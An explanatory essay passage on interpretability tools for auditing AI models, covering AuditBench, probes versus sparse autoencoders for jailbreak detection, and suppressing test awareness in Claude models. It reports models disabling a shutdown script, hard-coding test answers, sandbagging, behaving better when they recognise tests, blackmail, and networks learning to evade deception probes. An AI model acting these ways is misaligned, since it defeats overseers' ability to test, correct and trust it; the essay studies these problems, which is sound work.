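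The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses about the target's behaviour. When it could only chat with the target, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had another model write many varied prompts, ran them all on the target and gave the investigator the results, without using activations. When these prompts were plain text for the target to continue rather than chat messages, the success rate rose to 58.0%.

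The researchers also tried five tools that read or change activations. The table shows the average effect of adding one of them to chat.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitate evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitate evasive answers | Almost none |
| Documents | Also penalise confessions | −3.5 points |
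| Conversations | Also penalise confessions | −3.8 points |

An extra tool can distract the investigator. One tool pushed the target's activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the target then often admitted to faults it did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. The investigator also missed real clues, as with a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

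Tools that use a model's internals did well in some cases. One model criticised AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised the count to 8, and an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations, raised it to 14. However, two of the prompting tools raised it to 15.

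A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting one narrow behaviour changes a small and unusually readable part of a network, so behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

### A simple probe against a dictionary

Google DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether these were useful for a practical task, detecting users with harmful intentions. These included users who disguised a request with a jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025.

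The method to beat was a linear probe. It multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b, and a high score means harmful intent. A probe can use a sparse autoencoder's features in place of the raw activations x. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few features would not rely on accidental patterns in the training data and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

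To test this, they used prompt sources and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training, along with harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. On these new prompts, the ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999, meaning it almost always scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one. A probe with a single feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

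Part of the reason may be that the reconstruction leaves out information that signals harmful intent, just as it left out the 0.2 in the earlier toy dictionary. Consistent with this, linear probes trained on the reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to look for question marks. The researchers corrected this before training the probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the success of the linear probe that outperformed it. They thought that simpler methods could have found the same flaw.

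Both methods use the network's activations, but the probe performs better and requires less understanding, because nobody needs to know what its thousands of weights mean. The experiment is therefore evidence against using sparse autoencoders for this task, and it suggests that a network's internals can be useful even when we mostly don't understand them. Measuring how much the activations add would require comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the user's words.

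### The pragmatic turn and a test that stopped working

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that completely reverse-engineering networks was no longer the team's main goal. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable proxy task to stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

Sometimes the simplest way to investigate a model's behavior doesn't involve its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

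The team's main example of how knowledge of a model's internals can be useful is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the model's release, its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. Potts had predicted in August 2025 that behavioural tests would eventually start to fail.

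Anthropic's researchers found a direction for awareness of being tested by computing the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction from the activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Behavioural tests alone had been falsely reassuring. One pair of prompts was enough to find the direction, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

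The true rate outside tests could be higher or lower than 8%. It could be higher because the intervention removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, or lower because changing a model's activations can itself cause misbehaviour. Google DeepMind notes that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making blackmail more likely.

### Release assessments in 2026

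Anthropic has since made this kind of test a regular part of its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. According to *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case* (2026), a critical commentary, misaligned behaviour increased when this awareness was suppressed, with the largest rises in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts, but Anthropic still released the model.

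Knowledge of internals also helped explain a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of the model's activations led researchers to the training data responsible. This is good evidence that the method is useful, because people can read the data and confirm the explanation.

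Other findings are harder to confirm. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions suggested that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Such descriptions can be false, and this one can't be checked against any text. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that model's system card, describes an automatic search of training transcripts for unusually strong features. In one transcript, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The search found a transcript worth reviewing, but the label doesn't prove that the model saw its action as wrong.

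In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded from the model's internals that it is aware its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. This affects how to correct the behavior, because clearer instructions are the remedy for a model that doesn't know an action is forbidden, and this one would need something else.

In these cases, evidence from internals changed what Anthropic believed about a model's behaviour or its causes. It has had much less visible influence on larger decisions. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of the model's capabilities. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited incidents in cybersecurity tests, where people had observed its models' behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus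 4.8’s system card* (2026) had already argued that the "very low" estimate was more confident than Anthropic's methods justified.

### Lessons from a chess program

People can also learn about a subject by studying a network, as four grandmasters did with chess concepts taken from AlphaZero. Before showing the grandmasters any concepts, Schut and colleagues kept only those that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples.

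All four players improved, but four people are too few to estimate the gain reliably. If each had an even chance of improving by luck, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved, and practice alone would make that more likely. Researchers would need a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's best moves without the extracted concepts to isolate the value of knowing the internals.

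Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) presents the chess project, in which its author took part, as a model for science. Goodfire, which sells interpretability technology, hopes to extract knowledge from networks trained on proteins, genomes and materials. In January 2026 it reported using interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

### Using internals to guide training

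Barez (2026) complains in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that interpretability methods rarely connect understanding to action. Goodfire proposes a direct connection that it calls intentional design, in which developers would look at what a network is about to learn from each example and accept only the parts they want.

Suppose that the training text solves mathematics problems in the style of a pirate. The network will get better at mathematics, but it will also start to talk like a pirate. For each token, training calculates the gradient, which indicates how a small change in the activations would alter the error. Goodfire estimates how much the example affects a feature by

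effect = strength of the feature × (direction of the feature · gradient)

averaged over the tokens. If a pirate feature has a strength of 4 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the effect is 2. An automatic label tells developers that the feature is about pirates, so they can try to block that part of the lesson and keep the mathematics.

Deleting the pirate direction from each update eventually fails because the data still reward pirate speech, so the network learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says it has other methods for which training has not produced a workaround so far.

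Yudkowsky's warning about training against a detector of bad thoughts applies here too. A network trained to keep a deception probe's score low might become honest, or it might represent deception in a way the probe doesn't detect.

Goodfire accepts that naive versions have this flaw, but reports a way to reduce it. In its work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model as that copy processes text written by the model being trained. The model being trained therefore can't improve its score by changing its own activations and has to change what it writes. The method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

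That is encouraging, but the new model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. For hallucinations, developers can check for this by comparing the text with the facts, but they have no such check for a hidden goal.

Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for the final test. This would work best if the tools failed in different ways. But the company concedes that the most successful ones rely on the same assumption about how networks represent features, so a network that learned to evade one might evade the others too.

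### Does a method have to beat a baseline?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects to judging research on internals by its practical results. The essay distinguishes learning something real about how a model works from improving a measure such as the rate of deception. Research on internals takes extra effort, and under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with methods that don't. The author expects work that increases understanding to disappear unless it also wins on the chosen measure. Natural language autoencoders are the essay's example of a method that may neither increase understanding nor improve the measure, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be false.

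Pragmatists answer that a proxy task can be a test of understanding. Google DeepMind gives the auditing game as an example, because a team wins only by finding out what the model is pursuing. Researchers can also test a prediction derived from their explanation, in which case being right matters more than beating another method. For example, if they believe that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply.

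Practical tests can take understanding into account, but that doesn't settle which research is worth starting. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

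The Sonnet 4.5 work partly supports both. It began when a researcher wondered what would happen if the model believed it was not being tested, and it ended with a practical result. Jack Lindsey, who led the team at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide during the research.

Comparisons with baselines are also fairest when developers already know what they are looking for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, which developers can't produce for a problem they haven't thought of. Google DeepMind prefers simpler methods for a known target, but still regards sparse autoencoders as powerful tools for discovering things researchers didn't expect.

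### What a clean audit is worth

Partial understanding has helped developers find some problems and change some behaviour. Advocates of readable systems also want to rule problems out. Samuel Marks, a researcher behind the auditing game, told VentureBeat that it would provide "some assurance" if skilled auditors looked for hidden goals and found none.

We can use the AuditBench results to estimate how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that the chance is 10% before the audit, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. The best tool found 58% of the planted behaviours, so a clean audit with it lowers the chance to about 4.5%. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, so a clean audit lowers the chance only to about 8%.

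In AuditBench, the investigator had ten guesses, and a judge who knew the answer decided whether any was right. A real audit would probably give weaker assurance, because nobody knows the answer and someone would have to work out which guess to believe.

Auditors can also do badly when a model hides an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of their capabilities. Auditors who used behavioural methods and probes for deception classified only one of the five correctly. When they could also retrain the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

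Better tools would find more, but they still would not guarantee success. A short rule list or verified code can guarantee properties that people can specify, but nobody has established a comparable guarantee about honesty or hidden goals in a large network. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.
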